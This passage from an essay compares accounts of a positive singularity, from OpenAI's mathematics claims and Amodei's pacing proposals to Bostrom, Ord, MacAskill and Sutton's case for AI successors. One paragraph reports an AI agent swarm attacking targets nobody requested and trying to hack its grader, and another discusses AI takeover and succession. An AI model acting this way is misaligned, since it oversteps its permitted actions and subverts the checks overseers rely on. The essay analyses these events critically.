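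There is also a dispute about what the agents proved. The Clay Institute would accept any of four answers, two of which allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid. Most mathematicians care more about a fluid with no such force. Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem* explained that OpenAI's agents used an outside force for Navier–Stokes, although they claimed blow-up without one for the Euler equations, which leave out friction. Howlett's (2026) *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* called the route to the prize a "controversial loophole".

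The agents also had earlier work to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years showing how a carefully shaped force could make a fluid break down. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used this approach to prove blow-up for three sets of equations, the last being the Euler equations, and published hours before OpenAI because they felt forced to. They had also put their drafts into Codex. OpenAI said that its agents never saw this work before publication, but CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* quoted the company admitting that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

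Whether this counts as a "novel insight" depends on who must have the insight. If a new result is enough, Altman's milestone is met. But James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, said that mathematicians had found it very hard to extract any understanding from the 166 pages, and Gómez-Serrano said that "the paper doesn't teach us much" as it stands. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, compared the experience to skipping from the first ten minutes of a film to the last ten. This matters because Altman expects scientific progress to improve people's lives. Buckmaster thinks a real understanding of Navier–Stokes could lead to better models of turbulence and lift, but a proof this hard to understand doesn't yet give engineers anything to use.

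OpenAI then released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model on 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the others could contain errors. Computers can check the formal proofs quickly, but experts had already needed weeks to understand one paper, so it may be years before anyone knows which of the 722 matter. On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) discussed two weeks later. The same two-year rule applies to this even more famous problem.

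The episode also poses a problem for the second step of Altman's plan. He puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours and expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for about 29,000 such queries. The Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, needed millions of dollars' worth of computing and a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. Ordinary answers may become almost free while the most powerful uses of AI remain limited to those who can pay for them.

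### An intern, and then a researcher

OpenAI has set separate milestones for automating AI research, the work that Good's feedback loop depends on. In October 2025 Altman said the company aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but might not succeed.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in a post called *Research acceleration* that it had achieved the intern milestone. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement came on time, but OpenAI had chosen the definition and made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. That is consistent with the word "intern", but it also shows how far the company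 has to go by 2028 if "researcher" means a system that can decide which questions are worth asking.

An automated researcher would matter far more to the singularity than another solved theorem, because it could work on its own successor. How much AI already speeds up that work has to be measured, not inferred from the job title a company gives its software.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei likes the word "singularity" less than Altman does. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he used it for the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, and he rejected that idea. He also disliked the term "AGI" and wrote about "powerful AI" instead, meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do whatever a person can do through a computer and to work alone on tasks for days or weeks. Its owners could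 run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, creating what he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

He gave an economist's reason for expecting even this country to need years. More intelligence helps little when something else is scarce, just as more pilots help little when an air force has run out of planes. Cells grow at their own speed. Particle physicists already have more theories than data to test them with. Chaotic systems are hard to predict however clever the forecaster is, and laws and habits change slowly. Intelligence can find ways around some of these limits over time, so he expected progress to start slowly and then speed up.

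In biology, he thought the limits would still allow about a tenfold acceleration. By his estimate, roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Scientists could also have made many of them earlier. They had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, the next 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He very much doubted that a century of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

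Amodei's hopes go well beyond biology, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Area | What he hopes for 5–10 years after powerful AI | How anyone could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, at least 95% less cancer, cures for most mental illness, a lifespan of about 150 years | Medical statistics, except for lifespan |
| Poverty | Poor countries healthier than rich countries are today; in a "dream scenario", economies that grow by 20% a year | Health and income statistics |
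| Governance | Democracies with the upper hand, and fairer courts and public services within them | Partly, but people disagree about what counts |
| Work and meaning | Lives that centre on relationships and chosen projects, and an economy that supports people whose labour nobody needs | No agreed measure |

His figures for cancer and income are optimistic even on his own assumptions. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years, so his compressed century would have to achieve more than 100 years of progress at the current rate. He also says that growth of 20% a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa up to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of $2,000, income per person would reach about $12,400 after ten years, close to China's roughly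 $13,000, but only about $5,000 after five. Population growth would lower both numbers.

Amodei also hopes to see the human lifespan double, but he concedes in a footnote that people might achieve this within the period without knowing it, because nobody would have lived long enough to show it. To find out sooner, scientists would need reliable biological measures of ageing.

Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy by itself, and he thinks it could make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. So he proposes an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies secures the supply of chips, keeps them from its adversaries and gains military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to countries that accept its terms. His good outcome therefore includes one political side winning, and a government on the other side could consider it a defeat even if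 all his predictions came true. He admits that not everyone will share the political choices in his vision.

He is least sure about work. He thinks people can find meaning in doing things that an AI does better, as most of us already do with things other people do better. But he expects AI to eventually become so cheap and capable that the present economy stops making sense. He says a universal basic income might be a small part of the answer, but nobody has yet described the rest well.

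### Asking for more time

In the 2024 essay, Amodei explained why change would take time. He assumed that AI would probably help to build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine. Two years later he was much more worried and was asking for more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The two claims are compatible, since the earlier one was mostly about how soon AI would affect medicine and the economy.

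His other reason was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law prevents such agreements. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about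 controlling dangerous ones. He argued that now even "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, but President Trump rejected the idea.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic would begin by voluntarily waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on better ones. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic was also delaying part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

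The mathematician Olle Häggström was almost lost for words at the offer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed that there might be six more generations of models between the takeoff of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, far less than a year or two. Amodei had called the wait an experiment and a "first small step", which is fair, but the larger steps depend on governments.

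Some critics think even the year or two would not be enough. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that the United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so only an international agreement could provide the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei, much like Altman, asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job and hardly argues for it. The complaint is less damaging to Amodei, because he names the danger, proposes specific checks and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But nobody outside the company can say what evidence would convince it of that.

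Anthropic's commercial interests are harder to interpret than OpenAI's. In 2024 Amodei said he avoided talking much about AI's benefits because it can make a company sound like a propagandist. By late 2026 he was talking about its dangers, and some people suspected a promotional motive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions the possibility that the September essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when the second essay came out, so investors evidently didn't see the proposed limits as a threat. A slowdown that binds everyone would hurt a leading company less than one it adopted alone and might protect its lead, though it could also be the right policy.

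### Has it already begun?

In 2026 other heads of AI companies began to talk as Altman had in 2025. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in January that we had entered the singularity. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke more cautiously of its "foothills". Altman said again in July that the singularity was under way. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra was even AGI. If he is right, the greater-than-human intelligence in Vinge's definition has not arrived.

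It is hard to say what would prove Altman wrong. If life still feels normal, that is what he predicted, and if it becomes strange, the singularity is becoming more obvious. The mathematics of his smooth curve makes this worse. Suppose some measure of progress doubles every year. Each year then adds as much as all the years before it put together, whichever year you start from. Someone on the curve in 1950 would have seen the same wall ahead and the same plain behind as someone in 2025. A smooth exponential has no event horizon, so if Altman is right about the curve, nothing in its shape could tell him that we had passed one. (Whether change this gradual deserves to be called a singularity at all is a separate dispute.)

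Hassabis's foothills image can at least be proved wrong. It implies that much larger advances lie ahead, so it would be false if AI progress levelled off well short of superintelligence. But progress that follows an S-curve looks exponential at first, so we might find this out only years later.

A useful claim of arrival would name a measure, a threshold and a date. Altman comes close when he writes that the rate of progress will "obviously be quite different" if AI can do a decade's worth of research in a year. People could choose a field, agree beforehand on what a decade of progress in it looks like, and check. If no field had managed it by 2035, it would be fair to say that the takeoff had not started in June 2025. Amodei's forecasts are easier to check because people already count cancer deaths and incomes in Africa, but their starting date is unclear. In 2024 he counted his 5 to 10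 years from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which suggests that he thinks the period has started or is about to. If he said so plainly, the latest date for his forecasts would be 2036.

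## Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill: success as keeping good futures open

Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who all worked at Oxford, are warier than Amodei of describing an ideal future because they think people today know too little about what would be best. So they would mostly count the arrival of superintelligence as a success if it left humanity safe, better informed and still free to choose. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would have an AI do the reflecting about what to choose, but Ord and MacAskill want people to do it themselves and take their time.

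### A share for everyone

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly about how things could go wrong, but near the end he proposes a "common good principle", which says that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He argues that since everyone bears the risk, it is only fair that everyone shares the gains. He expects the gains to be so large that the winners would lose little by sharing them, and thinks a promise to share would give rivals less reason to race.

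One way to keep the promise is a "windfall clause". A company would keep its profits up to some enormous sum, such as a trillion dollars a year, and share anything above that with the whole world. If it made $10 trillion in a year, everyone alive would get about $1,100. No company has ever made a trillion dollars in a year, so signing such a clause today costs almost nothing.

The principle is easy to endorse because it doesn't specify what counts as a benefit or who decides. OpenAI's stated mission, for example, is to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its critics and managers disagree about whether it is doing so. Sharing the wealth also isn't enough to keep the future open, because a dictator could pay everyone a generous income and still make every important decision himself.

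### What is left to do

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which technology has reached its limits, governments are fair and nobody lacks anything. He asks what people would do all day there.

Losing their jobs would be the smaller problem for people, because they could fill their time with hobbies, families and learning. But the same technology would make much of that effort pointless too. Someone who runs to stay fit could take a pill instead. An AI would know what you wanted to buy better than you did, and a robot might be better than you at raising your child. People could even adjust their own brains to feel no boredom.

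Bostrom thinks several things would still be worth having. People could enjoy great pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. They would also have commitments that only they could fulfill, such as a promise that a friend wants them, not a machine, to keep.

I find the golf example less reassuring than the promise, because a golfer can stop caring about the game whenever she likes. But Bostrom doesn't present any of this as a blueprint. People formed their ideas about work and struggle in a world of scarcity, which is a good reason not to settle the details of a solved world now.

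### How long to wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist, none of whom will see a solved world if it takes too long to arrive. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, they stop ageing and have 1,400. Launching it now would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

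People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose that launching today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, and that each year of research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of 9.4 years. The other figures in this table follow from his assumptions:

| When people launch | Risk of extinction at launch | People now alive who die waiting | People now alive who survive the launch | Average years left |
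|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 0% | 50% | 700 |
| After 9.4 years | 19% | 21% | 64% | 910 |
| After 30 years | 2% | 53% | 46% | 668 |
| Never | None from AI | Everyone, eventually | – | 40 |

After 9.4 years, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of the people still alive would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would otherwise have survived the launch. The gain and the loss are about equal, so waiting longer no longer helps people alive today.

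The model overstates how many people would die soon. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 1% of the world's population a year. At that rate, about 7% of people would die in 9.4 years, not 21%. With the lower rate, his formula gives a best wait of about 20 years. That is probably too long, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best wait could still be well over 9.4 years.

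The table also shows that whether a delay is worthwhile depends on whose interests count. A 30-year delay is slightly worse than launching now for people already alive, but it gives humanity a 98% chance of surviving the launch. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued that if all possible future people count equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The 2026 paper leaves that perspective for later work.

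In a fuller model, Bostrom separates the years before anyone has AGI from a pause afterwards. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system and get help from it. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, to about 30%. The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, which would cut the risk to about 15% at the rates of progress he assumes. A pause of that length is close to the extra year or two that Amodei asked for.

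Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people in that scenario could also choose how fast to develop AGI, the best plan under the model would be to develop it immediately and then pause for about four years. This is good advice only if they do pause. Bostrom says the leading companies are only months apart, so the first to develop AGI might have very little time before a competitor caught up.

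Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom, however, says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In a note at the top of the paper's online version, he adds that a full judgement would have to include other important factors. The largest of these is the interests of people not yet born.

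### Security first, then reflection

Ord's argument centres on those future people. In *The Precipice* (2020), he defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse we could never recover from or a permanent dystopia. He estimated a one in six chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years, with AI as the largest single source of risk.

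Ord wants humanity to reach "existential security" first, which means getting the risk of existential catastrophe low and keeping it low. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his example. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last about 100 more centuries on average. But if people cut the risk by a tenth every century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

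The post points out that the risk doesn't have to keep falling if it is already low enough. A steady risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years. Either way, a few safe centuries couldn't confirm that humanity had reached existential security, because even at a risk of 1% per century, five centuries in a row would pass without a catastrophe 95% of the time. People would have to judge from the remaining dangers and the institutions that dealt with them.

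Ord would like humanity to begin a "Long Reflection" once it is secure. In a passage that *For A Deep Reflection* quotes, he writes that we could then "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". He hoped that people would eventually find out which future is best, or at least which one they would agree on after thinking as well as they could. Humanity would set out to achieve its full potential only after that. According to *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the same forum, Ord suggested the reflection might take centuries or more, while MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

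### Why survival may not be enough

Ord's plan begins with survival, but MacAskill thinks survival alone might secure only a small part of the future's potential value. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he estimates that humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but he expects a future in which we survive to be less than 10% as good as the best one we could feasibly reach.

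If those numbers are exactly 80% and 10%, the future is worth, on average, 8% of the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would raise that to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Leaving the risks alone but making sure that any surviving future was the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

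The figure of 10% seems very low. Most people would be delighted with a world like ours without war, poverty or disease. MacAskill thinks such a "common-sense utopia" might still fall far short, because people can live happily in a society that is making a terrible moral mistake, as slave-owners often did. Future people might mistreat billions of conscious digital minds, or use the resources of other star systems badly, without noticing anything wrong.

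In the collected series *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), MacAskill and the philosopher Fin Moorhouse also suggest that the value of a future may work like a product of many factors, so that one bad failure makes the total low even if everything else goes well. On this model, a society that scored 80% on each of ten factors would get only about 11% overall, since 0.8 to the tenth power is about 0.11.

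But the answer then depends heavily on how many factors someone lists. With a hundred factors at 80% each, the future would be worth about a five-billionth of the best one. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that, by MacAskill's own reasoning, improving the future could be astronomically more important than surviving. It also objects that every factor in the model lies between zero and one, so the model allows no future worse than nothing, though a future full of suffering clearly could be. MacAskill addresses this kind of worry in the series itself. He says that preventing such futures might even be the top priority, but expects them to be less common than missed chances to do good.

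MacAskill himself acknowledges a stronger objection, that improving the far future may be much harder than preventing a disaster, and nobody can remove the whole 72-point shortfall. A year's work on the far future would do only as much good as a year's work on survival if the share of the shortfall it removed were 36 times smaller than the share of the survival risk removed by the other. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable in value.

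### Viatopia

MacAskill's *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, the research organisation where he works, proposes aiming for "viatopia" rather than trying to design the best future now. Viatopia is a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Lost hikers can similarly head for higher ground to see better, even if they don't know where they should end up. The Long Reflection is one form that viatopia could take.

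He contrasts this with "utopianism", which means choosing an ideal society and working towards it. People have tried that since Plato, and their ideal societies usually look dreadful to later generations. He also rejects "protopianism", which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks superintelligence will bring too many problems at once for that to work, and people will need some way to decide which come first.

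His provisional list of conditions borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom. For a whole society, MacAskill suggests:

- material abundance, and advanced science and technology
- the ability to trade, and to cooperate well enough to avoid war
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

MacAskill also thinks a society must be able to choose its direction. It should keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values. Its debates should let better arguments win over time, and its decisions should give people as much as possible of what they value. These arrangements should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

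People could measure abundance and, roughly, the risk of war. They would find it much harder to tell whether better arguments were winning. If everyone came to agree, they might have found the truth, or someone very persuasive might have misled them.

### Who would stop people from rushing ahead?

A long reflection fails if one country decides it has reflected enough and starts settling the galaxy. Critics suspect that only something like a "singleton" could make everyone wait. This is Bostrom's term for a single agency, human or AI, with effective control at the highest level in the world.

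Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argued that many small choices, and not just a few dramatic decisions, add up within decades to changes that are impractical to undo. Nobody voted to build the modern world around cars, for example. A world government that prevented such changes for centuries would have to be far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People might also get so used to a static world that the reflection never ended.

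This is a strong objection to freezing society, which Ord didn't propose. He wrote that people need not finish the reflection before moving forward, but should be confident enough about the broad direction before each bold step that might be irreversible. That leaves much less to police, although someone still has to decide which steps are irreversible. A world government may not be necessary either, if powerful countries can keep binding agreements or if technology makes defence much easier than attack.

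The entry on the *Long reflection* includes a more awkward criticism, that removing nearly all existential risk would probably require people to make the large, irreversible decisions about global government and space that they were supposed to leave for the reflection. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker also asks whether people could keep a reflection going once they had started, and whether they would find the best future through it.

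Bostrom points out that a leading company could pause on its own, without any new authority, but only until a rival caught up. He warns that a strict international ban could last too long or lead towards a totalitarian world. If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each generation might have a selfish reason to extend the ban a little longer. A longer pause therefore needs more power to enforce and may be harder to end.

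### Who pays for waiting?

If a long reflection kept medicine at today's level, everyone now alive would die before it ended. Supporters of the reflection can reply that people could cure diseases and grow richer while they reflected, and would have to postpone only irreversible choices.

Bostrom's model supports this reply. Suppose people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, without AGI. Waiting 50 years would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now. Better medicine would therefore bring the interests of people alive today much closer to those of future generations. But if only superintelligence can provide that medicine, people would have to take the main risk before waiting became less deadly.

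### Does "keep options open" tell anyone what to do?

MacAskill criticises protopianism because it gives no guidance on whether to speed AI up, to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down and become wiser first. But his own list of viatopia's features includes both abundance and very low risk, with no indication of how much of one to give up for the other, so two people who both wanted viatopia could disagree about nearly every law on AI.

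The list also contains a conflict, because keeping futures open means letting people change their institutions, while making viatopia stable means making some of those institutions hard to change. Constitutions deal with this by making a few rules very hard to amend, but that lets the people who write those rules settle part of the future.

Viatopia still rules out a permanent dictatorship, however kind, and an AI with fixed values that no one could correct. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill also recommends preventing any person or group from using AGI to seize power, slowing the intelligence explosion, agreeing on rules for space and giving some rights to AIs. People need further arguments to choose between these policies when they conflict.

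### What if the important choices come first?

All three philosophers' ideas of success depend on people reaching a good position before anyone makes the important decisions. In early 2025, MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he took quite seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, which would leave very little time to build the institutions he describes. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked how AI companies and the public were supposed to agree before the irreversible changes began.

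MacAskill also worries that AGI could make it possible to lock in a set of values for a very long time. Human rulers die and their successors change their policies, but a government could enforce its laws with an AI that doesn't age and can be copied. Companies are also already deciding whether their AIs will simply obey or have values of their own, and later AIs may help train their successors in the same way.

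He suggests making early commitments explicitly temporary. Countries that couldn't agree on how to divide space could sign a treaty that expired after a fixed period, and try again when they knew more. This is one of his more practical ideas, but an expiry date protects only those who still have bargaining power when it arrives, because a country that had pulled far ahead by then could refuse to renegotiate.

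## Where the accounts of success conflict

All five accounts of a positive singularity promise longer lives, less poverty and more knowledge, but they describe different plans. The table compares what their advocates want, what they watch for along the way and what they would count as failure. The last column is partly inference, because Kurzweil and Altman have written much less about failure than about success.

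| Account | Target | Milestone | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's Friendly AI | An AI that does what humanity would want on reflection | A self-improving AI whose goals stay friendly | Extinction, or an AI that imposes its programmers' values |
| Kurzweil | People who have merged with AI | Human-level AI in 2029, brain links in the 2030s | Superintelligence that leaves people behind |
| Goertzel and Wood | Joy, growth and choice (Goertzel); a wonderful outcome that people steer towards (Wood) | Well-taught early AGIs (Goertzel); tripwires that developers heed (Wood) | Control by an elite (Goertzel); AGI that nobody can control (Wood) |
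| Altman and Amodei | Health and abundance at a pace people can live with | An automated AI researcher (Altman); cures for most diseases (Amodei) | Loss of control over AI, or too much power in too few hands |
| Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill | A safe, wise society that is still free to choose its future | Very low existential risk | Extinction, or values that nobody can ever change |

Advocates of the singularity disagree about whether humanity has to survive, who decides, whether one system should be in control, and whether success means one particular outcome. Four imaginary cases show how much their views differ.

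### A kind ruler that nobody chose

Suppose a single AI takes control of the world without a vote, and then governs kindly and well.

By Yudkowsky's 2004 standard, rule by an AI is a success if the AI acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes. A small team could switch it on without asking anyone, because its right to act would come from what people would want if they knew more. If the AI imposed its makers' idea of kindness instead, the outcome would be a failure even if everyone enjoyed it. Goertzel might accept such a ruler for a while, as he did with his AI nanny. Wood wants people to stay in charge, Altman wants superintelligence in many hands and Amodei wants democracies to prevail, so all three would probably call it a failure. MacAskill would too, if nobody could correct or replace the AI. Kurzweil says little about who should rule, and would mainly care whether people had merged with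 the AI.

The dispute is about whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent. When someone hands Fred the box he would have chosen, he can open it and see the diamond. People whose ruler claims to know what they would want after decades of reflection can't check that claim in the same way, and for years they might be unable to tell a mistaken ruler from a wise one. So even someone who thinks that only our considered wishes matter in the end has good reason to insist on a way to remove the ruler.

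### Plenty for everyone, power for a few

Now suppose that powerful AIs obey a few dozen people, who use them to end disease and poverty but keep all the power.

Amodei's hopes for health and income would come true, but his hopes for governance would not. The second step of Altman's plan, wide access to superintelligence, would fail too. The rulers could honour Bostrom's windfall clause in full, but MacAskill's viatopia and the freedom that Goertzel values would be out of reach. Kurzweil's milestones all concern bodies and minds, so he could count this as a success if the rulers let everyone merge.

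In 2000, Yudkowsky argued in *The Singularitarian Principles* that such a case could hardly arise, because the differences between people would be too small to matter to forces so far beyond them, which would be "like a tidal wave washing across a pond". That might be true of an AI with its own goals, but an AI that reliably obeys its owners would treat them very differently from everyone else. His rules excluded the case anyway. He compared a Singularitarian to a libertarian, who wants liberty for a whole society, whereas someone who wants liberty only for himself could just as easily support a dictatorship.

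A person dying of malaria might reasonably prefer a cure under an oligarchy to a vote without one. But under an oligarchy, plenty lasts only as long as the rulers choose to provide it. If there were a 1% chance each year that they or their heirs would stop, the chance of plenty lasting a century would be about 37%, and nobody else could improve those odds.

### Flourishing machines and no people

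Suppose instead that AIs live rich and happy lives across the galaxy, but humanity has died out.

If humanity ended and machines remained, Altman and Amodei would clearly have to call it a failure, since the benefits they promise are for people. Yudkowsky once thought even his "Shiva-Singularity" might be a goal worth sharing, but by the standard of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), this outcome would be a failure unless humanity would choose it on reflection. Goertzel's answer depends on how humanity ended, because he would not force anyone to give way to a machine. Kurzweil could accept this outcome if the machines had grown out of human minds. Ord, in *The Precipice*, counts any new moral agents we give rise to as part of "humanity", so he could not reject them just because they aren't biological.

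Some people would welcome such successors. The roboticist Hans Moravec called them our "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. He expected them to inherit our culture, which we already pass on by teaching rather than through our genes. He thought they would support us for a time and then seek their own fortunes, while we faded away like elderly parents.

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is the best-known recent advocate of this view. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that AIs, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed us:

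1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton sees this as a great stage in the history of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He said that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers can understand and change what they make. He thinks we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified.

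He also doubts that people have a right to so much control. According to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton told a 2023 conference that it is arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. He suggested treating some of them more like citizens, who can live together peacefully with different goals. (He did not mean self-driving cars.)

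Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen, and it could still be terrible. Patel accepted every step but objected anyway. He pointed out that we would not want to hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were human, so kinship is not enough. When Sutton said he was open to change because the world is in a bad state, Patel replied that a Russian who wanted to be rid of the tsar still had reason to ask what would come next. He thought we should treat AIs as good parents treat their children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning their lives. When Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, Patel said he thought not, but that people can still give their children a good education.

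The first step is also weaker than it looks, because people can agree to forbid one thing without sharing a single point of view. Almost every country, for example, has joined a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

The comparison with children leaves out how eight billion people disappeared, which is the most important fact about the case. Children usually outlive their parents without killing them. Sutton himself told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. Under that condition, humanity could disappear only if nobody wanted to go on living or to have grandchildren. The condition is therefore a much better argument for AIs living alongside people than for AIs replacing them.

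At the 2023 conference, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google offered a different reassurance, that there are virtually no cases in the historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This may be true of deliberate extermination, but smarter beings can wipe out others without hating them. People wiped out the moa, a giant flightless bird, within about two centuries of settling New Zealand.

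Nobody could be sure that the machines were flourishing, either, because there is no reliable test of whether an AI has experiences. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a dazzling civilisation in which no one is conscious, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. It would be reckless to give up humanity for successors who might feel nothing. There may be time to find out whether they would feel anything. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reported that Sutton expects superintelligent agents to take several decades, although he already calls the outcome an "unalloyed good".

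### Every benefit, a century late

Finally, suppose people get everything on the list, from cures to brain links, but it takes a hundred years of steady research and there is never an intelligence explosion.

Ord and MacAskill would have the most reason to celebrate, because humanity would have had time to think. Amodei would get the century of progress he hopes for, but not compressed into a shorter period. Wood would still want the outcome, but it would not meet his definition of a singularity, which has to run its course within a decade. The merger Kurzweil predicted would happen, but not by the date he gave. Goertzel would have the joy, growth and choice he wants, although he had hoped to become a superbeing himself.

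So most advocates see the singularity as a means of reaching their goals sooner. Speed matters a great deal to people alive today. At Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day, about 5.5 billion people would die in a century, though medical advances would lower that number.

The young Yudkowsky is the exception. He accepted that other Singularitarians might treat the singularity as a means to another end, but for him intelligence was central. He knew that he would have got everything wrong without the arguments he had learned in the previous five years. He believed there was at least one more argument, just as deep, that he had not found, and he called this "the ultimate reason I'm a Singularitarian". A healthy, rich world with only human-level minds might never find that argument.

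If the singularity is only a means to an end, advocates need to explain why people should not choose a slower, safer way to reach the same end. They usually answer that somebody will build superintelligence anyway. But someone could believe that nobody can prevent this and still think the project is a mistake.

### Gebru and Torres: the wrong goal

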